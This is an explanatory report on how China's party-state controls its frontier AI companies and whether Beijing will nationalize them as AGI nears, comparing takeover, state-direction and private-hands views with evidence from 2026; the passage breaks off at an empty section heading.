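# Party-state control of Chinese AI companies and the prospect of their nationalization

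## China's party-state, its AI companies and the meaning of nationalization

China's most advanced artificial intelligence comes mainly from private companies, including internet giants and startups only a few years old. The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, licenses their products, invests in some of them, keeps Party organizations inside many of them and can block their foreign deals, but mostly does not own them. Whether they will stay private is an open question, because many people in the field expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, to give whoever controls it large economic and military advantages.

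Americans have begun to ask the same question about their own companies. In early 2026 the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over military uses of AI. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the dispute brought the idea of nationalizing AI labs from specialist circles into public view. The Chinese state has far more power over private business than the US government does, and the Party stands above the government.

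### The Party above the government

The Party has 100.3 million members, about 7% of the population, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). Its Central Committee has 205 members and meets at least once a year. Of these members, 23 form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's highest decision-making body. The Standing Committee meets about once a week. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, chairs its meetings and sets their agendas. Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes a division of labour in which the Party decides policy and the state carries it out.

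The same people hold posts in both the Party and the government. Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, is also premier, and so heads the State Council, the cabinet that runs the ministries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2024), interlocking Party and government hierarchies extend down to small towns. Ministries also have their own Party committees. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, Sheehan writes that real political power lies in those committees and in the reporting lines that run up to the Party.

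The Party also has commissions for important fields. These are small groups of senior leaders that set direction and use a government agency as their office. One such agency is the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* explains that the CAC has one staff and two names, one as a state office and the other as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, does so now.

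Science policy followed the same pattern in March 2023, when a reorganization created the Central Science and Technology Commission and made the science ministry its executive body. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the commission the power to set national research tasks, arrange the work of national laboratories and coordinate military with civilian science. China's State Council reported that State Councilor Xiao Jie justified the change to legislators by citing technological competition and "external containment and suppression". If Beijing decided to run AI as a single national project, this commission would be the obvious body to design it.

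Seven bodies matter most to an AI company:

| Body | Role | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates internet content, data and public AI services | Require a company to register and test a model before release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI policy across ministries | Steer funding and computing projects; review foreign investment for security |
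| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Oversees industrial uses of AI | Set technical standards, test and certify products, co-sign the CAC's rules |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises top leaders on the course of science | Fund large research projects |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Leads science policy for the Party | Choose national research tasks and the laboratories that take them on |
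| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) | Acts as owner of the large state firms under central government | Tell those firms to buy AI, build computing centres or partner with a lab |
| Provincial and city governments | Compete to host AI companies | Offer subsidies, capital and customers; watch over the companies on their territory |

The arrangement is less tidy than a table suggests. The NDRC's coordinating role, for example, has never been public. According to Sheehan, top leaders gave it the job after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, while they were rethinking how to balance controlling technology companies with encouraging them. Even close observers are unsure how well the coordination works. Its effect does show in the order of signatures on regulations, which the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, treats as a measure of bureaucratic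 rank. The NDRC signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Joint authorship has become normal, as when eight agencies, including SASAC, signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

SASAC has no direct authority over private labs. Its influence comes through the state firms, which it has pushed to expand their computing capacity and support AI projects across industry. It would matter much more after a takeover, because it or a local counterpart would be a natural holder of the lab's shares.

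Local governments also promote and protect AI companies. Liaoning, a province in the industrial northeast, aims to build a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027, and many other provinces have their own plans. In Zhejiang, the home province of the lab DeepSeek, authorities reportedly screen investors before they meet the company's leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. A lab may therefore have a protector in its provincial capital, a regulator at the CAC and a sponsor at the NDRC, each with different aims. None of them could plausibly nationalize a leading lab without a decision from the top of the Party.

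### The frontier labs

The term frontier lab covers any company, or unit of a company, that trains AI models near the best in the world. Seven Chinese names recur:

- DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and became famous worldwide in early 2025 with its R1 model.
- Moonshot, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models.
- Zhipu, which also goes by Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing.
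- MiniMax, a Shanghai startup, makes models for text, speech and video.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, trains the Qwen models.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, trains a family called Hunyuan.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and makes Seedance, one of the most capable video generators.

The field is wider than this list. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, while the American frontier consists largely of three companies. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that this breadth strengthens China as a country, because it can remain competitive if one or two companies fall behind. Having so many competitors also complicates nationalization. A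 government that wanted to own the leading AI developers would have to choose one early or take over several at once, and a company it left out might overtake its choice within a year.

How close these labs were to the frontier in late 2026 depends on the measure used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent figure, comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models on sale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model in the world was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337 on a composite index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newest Claude model scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since then.

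Some other measurements put the gap higher and some put it lower. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that at its October launch, Moonshot's model scored 55 on another independent index, three points below the leader and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. These figures cover different models at different dates, so they conflict less than they seem to. They also leave out models that companies in either country have not released.

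Overall scores can hide weak spots. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot's previous model scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Hacking is one of the abilities most likely to interest a security service. A fair reading for the end of 2026 is that Chinese labs are about three months behind US labs in general ability, and possibly further behind in some sensitive skills. The labs are therefore close enough to be a strategic asset, but the gap gives Beijing reason to worry about slowing them down.

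### Owning a company by contract

It can be hard to say who owns a Chinese technology company because of a structure called the variable interest entity, or VIE. Chinese founders have long wanted foreign capital, but Chinese law bars or limits foreign ownership in many internet businesses. In a VIE, an offshore company controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of owning its shares.

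In a hypothetical example, the founder of a chatbot maker called Lantern and a colleague, both Chinese citizens, own all the shares of Lantern Beijing, which holds the operating licences. The founder also sets up Lantern Cayman, a Cayman Islands company, and sells its shares to investors in New York and Singapore. Lantern Cayman then opens a wholly owned consulting firm in Beijing, which signs contracts with Lantern Beijing and its two owners. Lantern Beijing agrees to pay nearly all its profit to the consulting firm as service fees. The two owners sign over their voting rights to the consulting firm, pledge their shares to it as security and give it an option to buy those shares for a token sum if the law ever allows it. An investor who buys a tenth of Lantern Cayman can expect about a tenth of Lantern's profits but owns no part of the company that holds the licences.

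Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all grew under arrangements of this kind. The foreign investors' claim depends on the contracts, so the state could nationalize the business without touching any offshore shares, either by refusing to recognize the contracts or by having the two citizens in Beijing transfer their shares. It could also buy a small holding in the onshore company without dealing with the offshore investors. Companies whose founders raised money inside China have no such gap between legal and real owner, so a takeover would differ from lab to lab.

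### Four things people mean by nationalization

Forecasts about Chinese AI often use the word without saying which of four outcomes they have in mind.

The oldest meaning of nationalization is full expropriation, in which the state takes all of a company's shares or assets, with or without compensation, and the founders and investors lose their stakes. If this happened to DeepSeek, it would become a state-owned enterprise (SOE), a company that central or local government owns or controls.

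A controlling state stake leaves private shareholders in place but gives a state body enough votes to choose the board and outvote the other shareholders. The state might buy the stake at market price or get it cheaply from owners in no position to refuse. The company could keep its name, managers and stock market listing.

The government could merge a company into a state project without acquiring its shares. It would move the researchers, computers and trained models into a national laboratory, a state firm or a new organization. What remains of the company might go on selling chatbots. People who draw comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, usually mean something like this.

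When the state directs a private AI lab, officials decide matters such as which customers it may serve, which chips it uses, when it releases a model or whether its staff may travel, but the shareholders keep their shares. The Cairo Review prefers the term "state steering" for this, and argues that Beijing can make a lab work as a national asset while it remains nominally private.

Expropriation, a controlling stake and merger into a state project count as formal absorption because each transfers ownership, controlling votes, or the lab's essential people and property to a state body. State direction, however tight, does not count because it is control without ownership. A special management share, which is a state holding of about 1% that carries board or veto rights, also falls short, as does a minority investment by a state fund. In 2026 the National AI Industry Investment Fund, the central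 state-backed fund for AI, was reportedly finalizing talks to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?*. At the time, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other American labs. Neither government's investment would amount to nationalization unless it brought control.

A change of ownership is the better test of nationalization for a forecast because it is easier to verify from outside than the strength of informal pressure from officials. It also changes who collects the profits, who appoints the managers and how easily the state can later give up control. A good objection is that a lab could lose control of every important decision while its shareholders stayed the same. The Cairo Review focuses instead on who holds the models, who may release them, who has access and who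 makes the final decision, and it places seizure of the company at the far end of a continuum.

### Three views of what Beijing will do

On the takeover view, Beijing will absorb the leading labs as AGI nears, because the Party will not leave such important technology in private hands. On the direction view, Beijing will leave the labs' ownership alone but decide what they do on the matters it cares about, because its existing powers already give it what a takeover would. On the private-hands view, Beijing will neither take over the labs nor direct them closely, because it needs their speed, talent and capital to keep up with the United States.

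Much of the disagreement is about whether the state's existing powers would be enough to control a lab that was close to AGI and had reasons to resist. Those powers work on companies that want to please the government, but nobody has seen them tested on such a lab. Views also differ on whether a takeover would drive researchers away and whether a lab that reported to officials would fall behind its rivals. Another question is what China's leaders believe about AI, since a government that sees it mainly as a tool for factories and hospitals has little reason to seize a chatbot company.

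Each side can cite precedents, from the state takeovers of the 1950s to the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 and later eased. The Carnegie Endowment finds a recent cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. By 2025 that pattern no longer gave a clear prediction, because the AI companies looked strong while the wider economy was weak. It is also unclear whether a cycle that formed around shopping apps and recommendation algorithms would hold for AGI, since Beijing might respond to falling behind by giving the labs more freedom or by taking them over.

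## The case that Beijing will take over frontier labs as AGI nears

The most detailed forecast of a takeover by Beijing is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, China's leader starts nationalizing AI research in mid-2026. That date has passed with no sign of a takeover, but the scenario's reasoning could still hold for a later year.

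### Why AGI might end private ownership

The argument starts from the power AGI would give whoever controls it. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, warns that a person or small group who could make a superhuman AI serve their goals might gain control over humanity's future. A Chinese founder in that position would be a domestic rival to the Party, regardless of what the United States did. The Party has acted against much smaller threats. When Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial technology company, grew too powerful, regulators stopped its stock market listing and forced it to restructure. The Diplomat cited that episode in December 2024 when it argued that Beijing's fairly hands-off treatment of AI could soon change.

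The Party also has reasons to want AGI for itself. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes AGI as a top-priority project in China's increasingly centralized technology planning. Achieving it would close the gap with American companies and let the party-state shape how intelligent systems behave, where people use them and how China exports them. Owning the labs would strongly guarantee that influence, because the state could replace managers who disagree.

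The most practical reason for a takeover is the shortage of chips. US export controls limit what China can buy, and dozens of companies share what it has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay defending the scenario, sets out the arithmetic:

| Who holds the chips | Share of the world's advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| All users in the United States, 2024 | about 75% |
| All users in China, 2024 | about 15% |
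| Google | about 15% |
| OpenAI | 5–10% |
| DeepSeek | barely 1% |
| One pooled Chinese project (scenario) | 10% |
| Leading US company, 2026–27 (forecast) | 15–20% |

While China's chips are spread across many companies, DeepSeek has less than a tenth of Google's supply. A project that pooled them would have between half and two-thirds as many chips as the leading American company. China probably could not make up the difference with talent, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In one model, having a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best in the field, makes progress only 25 times faster. Private labs have good reason to keep their chips, since they have customers to serve and competitors to beat, but a state owner could order them to give the chips up.

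Security is another reason for Beijing to take over the labs. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to take a 2.5-terabyte file from the leading American lab in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, which do little damage because China has moved much of its computing to a closed site with no outside connections. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a secure American project would require, from vetting staff to protecting the chip supply chain, and Beijing could reason the same way about its own labs.

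This argument is weak as long as the leading Chinese labs publish their weights, since anyone can download them instead of stealing them. It would become much stronger if a lab trained a model that the government considered too dangerous to release. But the AI Futures Project concedes that many researchers would quit if a government isolated them on a military base and banned their phones.

A breakthrough by a rival could remove Beijing's remaining reasons to delay a takeover. As long as AI improves gradually, Beijing gains from letting several companies compete at their investors' expense. It could gain less from waiting if an American system could do AI research by itself, because a small lead could then grow quickly. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China is only two months behind in August 2027, but American AI speeds up research 25-fold and Chinese AI only 10-fold. A leader who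 believed those numbers might accept the disruption of a takeover to avoid falling permanently behind.

American policy could also push Beijing toward taking over its frontier labs. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that as it becomes more plausible that frontier AI could enable catastrophic attacks, the case for US controls on China grows stronger, and China has more reason to see American labs as part of a national-security project. Triolo is criticizing Anthropic, which has urged the United States and its allies to try to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese officials who read such proposals may conclude that they need their own national project.

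### The takeover in AI 2027

By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American lab. The General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing to software, but hawks in the Party argue that China can no longer ignore the race to AGI. The General Secretary then commits fully to AI.

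The takeover begins with a mechanism for AI companies to share information. At first they exchange only ideas, while each finishes its current work. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their data centres. Over about a year, the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent.

The government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing and offices for the researchers. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone. The rest of the computing power keeps the economy running, for example by powering recommendation algorithms, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. By August 2027, DeepCent uses nearly all of China's AI computing power.

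The account calls this nationalization, although it is about people, chips and models, with little about shares. It describes a merger of companies into a state project, which is a form of formal absorption.

### What happened instead

The scenario described China's technical position well. It projected that China would have computing power equal to about 3 million Nvidia H100 chips in mid-2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million, though its count includes chips abroad that Chinese users can reach remotely. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites an Epoch AI estimate that China has 11.5% of the world total, close to the scenario's 12%. The scenario also projected that smuggling would continue, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China illegally through Malaysia.

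The story probably overestimates the gap between U.S. and Chinese labs. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two to three months in 2026, down from an earlier 12 to 14 months, although some other measurements are higher. A smaller gap matters because the leader in the story acts out of fear of falling behind.

The political forecast did much worse, because the labs kept expanding as rivals instead of merging. In June 2026, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, and that Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a domestic stock listing on its own pursuit of AGI. The state's talks with DeepSeek, which The Wire China reported, were about an investment, not a merger. There is no public sign of a zone like the one forecast at Tianwan, or of a single project using close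 to half of China's chips.

A secret arrangement for sharing ideas is harder to rule out, because outsiders might not notice it. But Chinese labs have less need of one than the companies in the story do, because they already learn a great deal from one another's published models. The Diplomat noted that the government had helped to organize a repository for these models.

The AI Futures Project has revised its timing but has not published a clear verdict on its forecast of a state takeover in China. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, pushed back their forecasts for superhuman coding AI during 2025, then brought them forward in the first quarter of 2026. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but it covered only 2025, before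 the takeover was due. The titles of the project's later posts, up to 2 October 2026, mention AI timelines and proposals for regulation but not a review of the takeover forecast.

If the timing of Beijing's takeover depends on how advanced AI is, progress at 65% of the forecast pace would delay its start from mid-2026 to roughly early 2027. The missed date is therefore weaker evidence against the view than it first appears. Kokotajlo also told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few specific claims. However, *AI 2027* described its forecasts through 2026 as substantially better grounded than its later ones. If the labs are still separate and private at the end of 2027, slower AI progress will be a much less convincing explanation.

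### Who else expects a takeover

Many American writers expect Beijing to increase its control over AI companies, but few predict a change of ownership. The Diplomat forecast "more intervention", which could mean funding or regulation. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Antonio-Vila, 2025) covered a report that warned of a state-directed campaign to dominate AI, though a government can run such a campaign through private companies. The report was by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group.

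The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, a proposal that Harris and Harris discuss. Because the project would be American, the proposal is evidence of how officials think about a race, but only indirect evidence of what China will do. Forecasters on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were more sceptical about China. The market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* showed a 9% chance that the Party would nationalize AI research on the scenario's schedule.

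Chinese views are harder to judge. On a visit to China in 2024, the writer Benjamin Todd met many researchers who felt that Beijing had yet to "wake up" to the importance of AI, according to The Diplomat. Todd suggested that more government investment could close much of the remaining gap with the United States, but investment would fall well short of a takeover. Chinese outlets tend to avoid the subject. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study of the first few days of reaction, found that many reports left out DeepCent and the race with the United States. This silence is therefore poor evidence that nobody in Beijing is considering a takeover.

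### Pooling chips without owning companies

China may not need to own its AI labs even if it needs to pool the chips they use. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes a large infrastructure programme to organize scarce computing power for training AI models. The state-backed Peng Cheng Lab leads one of the programme's initiatives, and the authorities arrange partnerships to combine different organizations' resources. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the latest five-year plan, analyst Kendra Schaefer writes that US export controls are pushing China towards policies that get more output from the chips it has.

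Supporters of the takeover view can reply that voluntary pooling works badly. A lab that expects to compete with its partners next year will be reluctant to share its best chips or ideas. The consultancy Sinolytics found that technical hurdles and institutional inefficiencies were still holding back China's national computing network.

A new owner could overrule a reluctant lab, but would inherit its technical problems. Even in *AI 2027*, the merged project has to combine chips of different makes and ages, which makes its training slower and more likely to fail. The government could also steer new chips to a favoured lab without buying the others. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, now proposes something similar for a different purpose in *AI 2040*, its July 2026 plan for delaying superintelligence. The plan depends on cooperation between Washington and Beijing. According to Astral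 Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and put all AI chips in data centres that both could inspect. Beijing would then have enormous power over every Chinese lab without owning any of them.

The chip shortage is therefore a strong argument for central coordination but a weaker one for nationalization. It would support a takeover only if the labs resisted sharing and Beijing could not compel them by controlling supply.

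### Whether Beijing sees a race

The takeover forecast also assumes that China's leaders see themselves in a race to AGI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes the evidence for this in 2025 as ambiguous. Private companies were doing most of the development, officials were concentrating on practical uses, and China had nothing like a Manhattan Project. The idea of a race also has a history in Washington, where a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations appears to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Forecasters who take the race for granted may be attributing an American view to Chinese leaders.

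Beijing may also see lower stakes in reaching AGI first. Asia Society argues that AGI would be a changing set of technologies that competitors could copy, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If China can expect to catch up within months, coming second is tolerable and Beijing has less to gain from a takeover. China has also narrowed the gap during years of tightening US export controls, while its labs were privately owned.

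The Chinese state was funding AGI research well before ChatGPT. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020. A year later, a state research institute, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for AGI under Chinese control. But according to CSET, the Wuhan platform's immediate purpose was to spread AI through local industry, science and commerce. Chinese officials can therefore prioritize AGI without sharing the belief, central to AI 2027, that a lead of a few months could decide the balance of power. A visible American breakthrough might persuade them, and the takeover forecast depends heavily on whether it would.

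## The case that Beijing can direct the labs without owning them

Control over chip supply could let Beijing pool computing power without buying any labs. Those who think the state can direct labs without owning them argue that it could also get nearly everything else it might want from an AI company this way, such as early access to its models and a say in who may invest.

The fullest version of this argument is the 2026 essay on nationalization in The Cairo Review by Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy at the consultancy DGA Albright Stonebridge Group. The firm works with semiconductor and social media companies, according to a profile in The Wire China, so it has a commercial interest in how Washington treats Chinese technology.

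### Why a takeover might add little

Triolo argues that the state's power over business gives Beijing less reason to take a company's shares, because it can already use security reviews, data rules, model registration, state purchasing, chip allocation and informal instructions. Many people in Washington, by contrast, assume that Beijing could nationalize its leading labs overnight.

Suppose officials wanted a lab to withhold a model that was unusually good at hacking. The CAC could delay its registration, a state-owned cloud provider could stop renting computers to the lab, and a local official could call the founder. The lab would probably give way, without any change in its ownership.

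Triolo expects the state to build a "strategic exoskeleton" around the AI industry. The latest five-year plan provides for model evaluation, government purchases of computing services, and national monitoring and allocation of computing power. A lab that trains on state-run computers, sells to state firms, and has to pass state tests must keep officials satisfied, even if the state does not own it.

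Official language supports this reading up to a point. The "two unwavering principles" commit the Party to supporting both state and private business. "AI Plus" aims to spread AI through the whole economy, and a single closed project would serve that aim badly. "Self-reliant and controllable" technology is technology that depends less on foreigners and that the state can govern, and neither requires state ownership. But these phrases are so broad that they rule out very little. Support for private business, for example, was also official policy during the technology crackdown that began in 2020.

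The argument is weaker for secret military work, where a government usually wants its own people guarding the weights. Triolo sees no evidence that the labs are deeply involved in China's military-industrial complex. If that is right, this is a small problem for now. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is more suspicious. It treats the open release of Chinese models as a deliberate state strategy, and its report on those models has an annex on Zhipu and the People's Liberation Army's Cyberspace Force. Triolo thinks that describing the labs as "nationalized in all but name" is incomplete, because Beijing also needs them to stay inventive and commercially successful.

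### When Beijing would consider harder measures

Triolo names five conditions:

- A lab or model becomes strategically indispensable and the lab resists state guidance, especially on military, security or social-governance uses.
- A major incident occurs, such as a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or politically sensitive information spreading beyond regulators' control.
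- China faces a war or acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten its access to computing power.
- The United States or an allied lab crosses a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's. Triolo thinks this may be the most important condition.
- Beijing loses control over computing power, for example because labs use offshore data centres, foreign cloud services or foreign capital in ways it finds unacceptable.

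Even then, Triolo doubts that Beijing would begin with expropriation. It would tighten licensing, extend the party-state's presence inside the company, demand access to its models and control its supply of computing power. It could also push the company into partnerships with state firms or national laboratories, restrict overseas access to its models and issue direct orders. Triolo does not rank these measures but puts all of them before formal nationalization, which Beijing would reserve for cases where they had failed or a company had become both central and unmanageable.

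Some of the conditions are already partly met. Chinese users use chips abroad remotely, and several of the largest technology companies raised foreign money through VIEs. Anthropic has withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report published by The Straits Times.

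Triolo's conditions leave a lot of room for interpretation. Every private company's incentives differ somewhat from the state's, so a takeover soon after an American breakthrough would fit both these conditions and *AI 2027*. The two forecasts differ most while AI improves gradually, and they are closer on what would follow an American breakthrough, which is the situation that matters most.

### The state as a platform company

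Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers a reason why Beijing might buy small stakes even though, as Triolo explains, it could do without ownership. In a June 2026 essay in The Wire China, she calls the Chinese system "platform state capitalism", an idea she developed with S. Alex Yang of London Business School.

A platform company makes money by bringing other businesses and customers together, as Uber does without owning the cars. In *The Platform State*, a 2026 Sinica podcast, Zhang and Yang say the Chinese government does something similar. It helps to create a market, using subsidies and other tools, sets standards and rules for the companies that enter, and then stops valuable technology from leaving. Officials do not need to know in advance which companies will succeed, because competition shows them. More than 400 makers of electric vehicles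 have left the Chinese market since 2018.

In Zhang's view, the National AI Industry Investment Fund fits this pattern. It started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund, and it looks for investments ranging from chip design to AI applications. Its stake in DeepSeek, which Sinica describes as small but voting, is therefore meant to do more than support a national champion. If DeepSeek's models run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, developers around the world have more reason to use Chinese hardware. The fund could gain from that even if another lab later overtook DeepSeek.

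Private companies invest in the same way. Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, partly through credits for its cloud service. The credits tie the startups to Alibaba's computers without Alibaba having to own the startups.

The effect of the state's investment is unclear. DeepSeek had reportedly adapted its V4 models to Huawei's chips while the fund was still negotiating, so its cooperation with Huawei does not show that a stake was necessary. Zhang has also previously interpreted state investment differently. In *Angela Huyue Zhang*, a Project Syndicate interview about the technology crackdown, she cited purchases by government-backed funds and companies as an example of the state advancing while private business receded. Both interpretations could be right, since the crackdown had weakened consumer technology companies, while AI companies are now growing quickly.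 It would help to know whether the fund ever votes against DeepSeek's founder and whether it also invests in DeepSeek's rivals.

The platform theory is also least useful if AGI proves decisive. Yang and Zhang concede that if AGI brings outsize rewards to whoever develops it first, the United States may well keep its lead. Their case for China's approach depends on the value of cheap AI in widespread use. Letting many companies compete makes most sense while nobody knows which will win. If one lab pulled clearly ahead, Beijing would learn less from further competition and might want more control over the winner. The analogy does not rule this out, because platform companies sometimes sell their own products, as Amazon does alongside its merchants' goods.

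### How Beijing used its powers in 2026

The clearest test so far involved Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders that Meta had bought for $2 billion. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the purchase, and the sale was completely undone. The state got its way without taking Manus over, although Manus was not a frontier lab.

Beijing then turned to the labs themselves. The Straits Times reported that the commerce ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Officials also raised the possibility of restricting who could fund AI startups. Triolo expected limits on overseas access, among other measures, to come before any seizure. But the meetings took place at about the time the essay appeared, so they are better evidence for its reasoning than for his ability to predict events.

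On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers models in the world's top ten for capability, among others, and companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. It does not cover access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers use a model without receiving a copy. Six days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could keep releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company had immediately confirmed this. If the announcement was accurate, two leading labs complied more than three weeks before public comment on the draft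 was due to close.

The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, reads the proposal as showing that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now. That fits the direction view well, but it also fits the private-hands view, because the two labs were allowed to carry on much as before. Beijing can have the power to direct a lab without using it often, and on the Sinica podcast, Zhang and Yang describe its regulation of generative AI as light.

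Most of these measures also work by stopping a company from doing something. A national AGI project would also need the labs to make sacrifices, such as handing over chips or dropping profitable products. There is little public evidence that Beijing can get these from a frontier lab it doesn't own, so this is where a takeover would add the most to its control.

### What would count against the view

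The view that Beijing can direct the labs without owning them can become impossible to disprove. If the labs stay private, its supporters can conclude that steering worked, and if Beijing seizes one, they can conclude that steering failed and Triolo's conditions had been met. Triolo's terms make the view even harder to test. He calls China's measures "state steering" and similar American ones "soft nationalization", and places both countries closer to "functional nationalization" than to seizure.

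A stricter definition helps. Beijing directs a lab when officials change an important decision that the lab would otherwise have made differently. Routine licensing does not qualify, and neither does an investment that leaves the lab's plans as they were. With that definition, the three views give different answers about what should happen:

| Event | Takeover view | Direction view | Private-hands view |
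|---|---|---|---|
| A lab gets close to AGI, obeys costly orders and keeps its owners | Evidence against | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| The state absorbs a lab that had obeyed its orders | Evidence for | Evidence against | Evidence against |
| A lab openly defies an important order and keeps its chips, managers and customers | Evidence against | Evidence against | Evidence for |
| The state absorbs one defiant lab after other measures fail, and leaves the rest private | Weak evidence for | Evidence for | Evidence against |

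The best test of the two views would be an obedient lab on the verge of AGI. If the takeover view is right, Beijing would absorb the lab simply because it was so powerful. Under the direction view, the owners would keep the lab unless a crisis had convinced Beijing that orders were no longer enough.

Outsiders may struggle to tell obedience from independence. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the export rules were still open for comment. The model was probably capable enough to fall under the draft rules, but the CCTV-linked announcement in October had named only DeepSeek and MiniMax. The release was an example of state direction if Moonshot had private clearance, but a small example of a lab acting on its own if it went ahead without it. Companies that guess what officials want and act on it are even harder to classify, because there may never be an order to observe.

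Beijing could succeed in directing the labs and still hold them back. Triolo warns of gradual over-steering, in which the state's demands become so heavy that they drive away talent and discourage experiments. The labs would then obey Beijing but fall behind their American rivals. This would confirm that Beijing can control private labs, but it would undercut the claim that control without ownership avoids the damage a takeover would do.

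## The case that Beijing will leave the labs in private hands because it needs them

People who expect the labs to stay private argue first that a takeover could drive researchers away and slow the labs down even faster than heavy state direction could. They also think officials control the labs less firmly than the state's many powers suggest, so Beijing has to bargain for some of what it wants. Much of the evidence for this view comes from writers, including Triolo, who accept only part of it.

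### What a takeover could break

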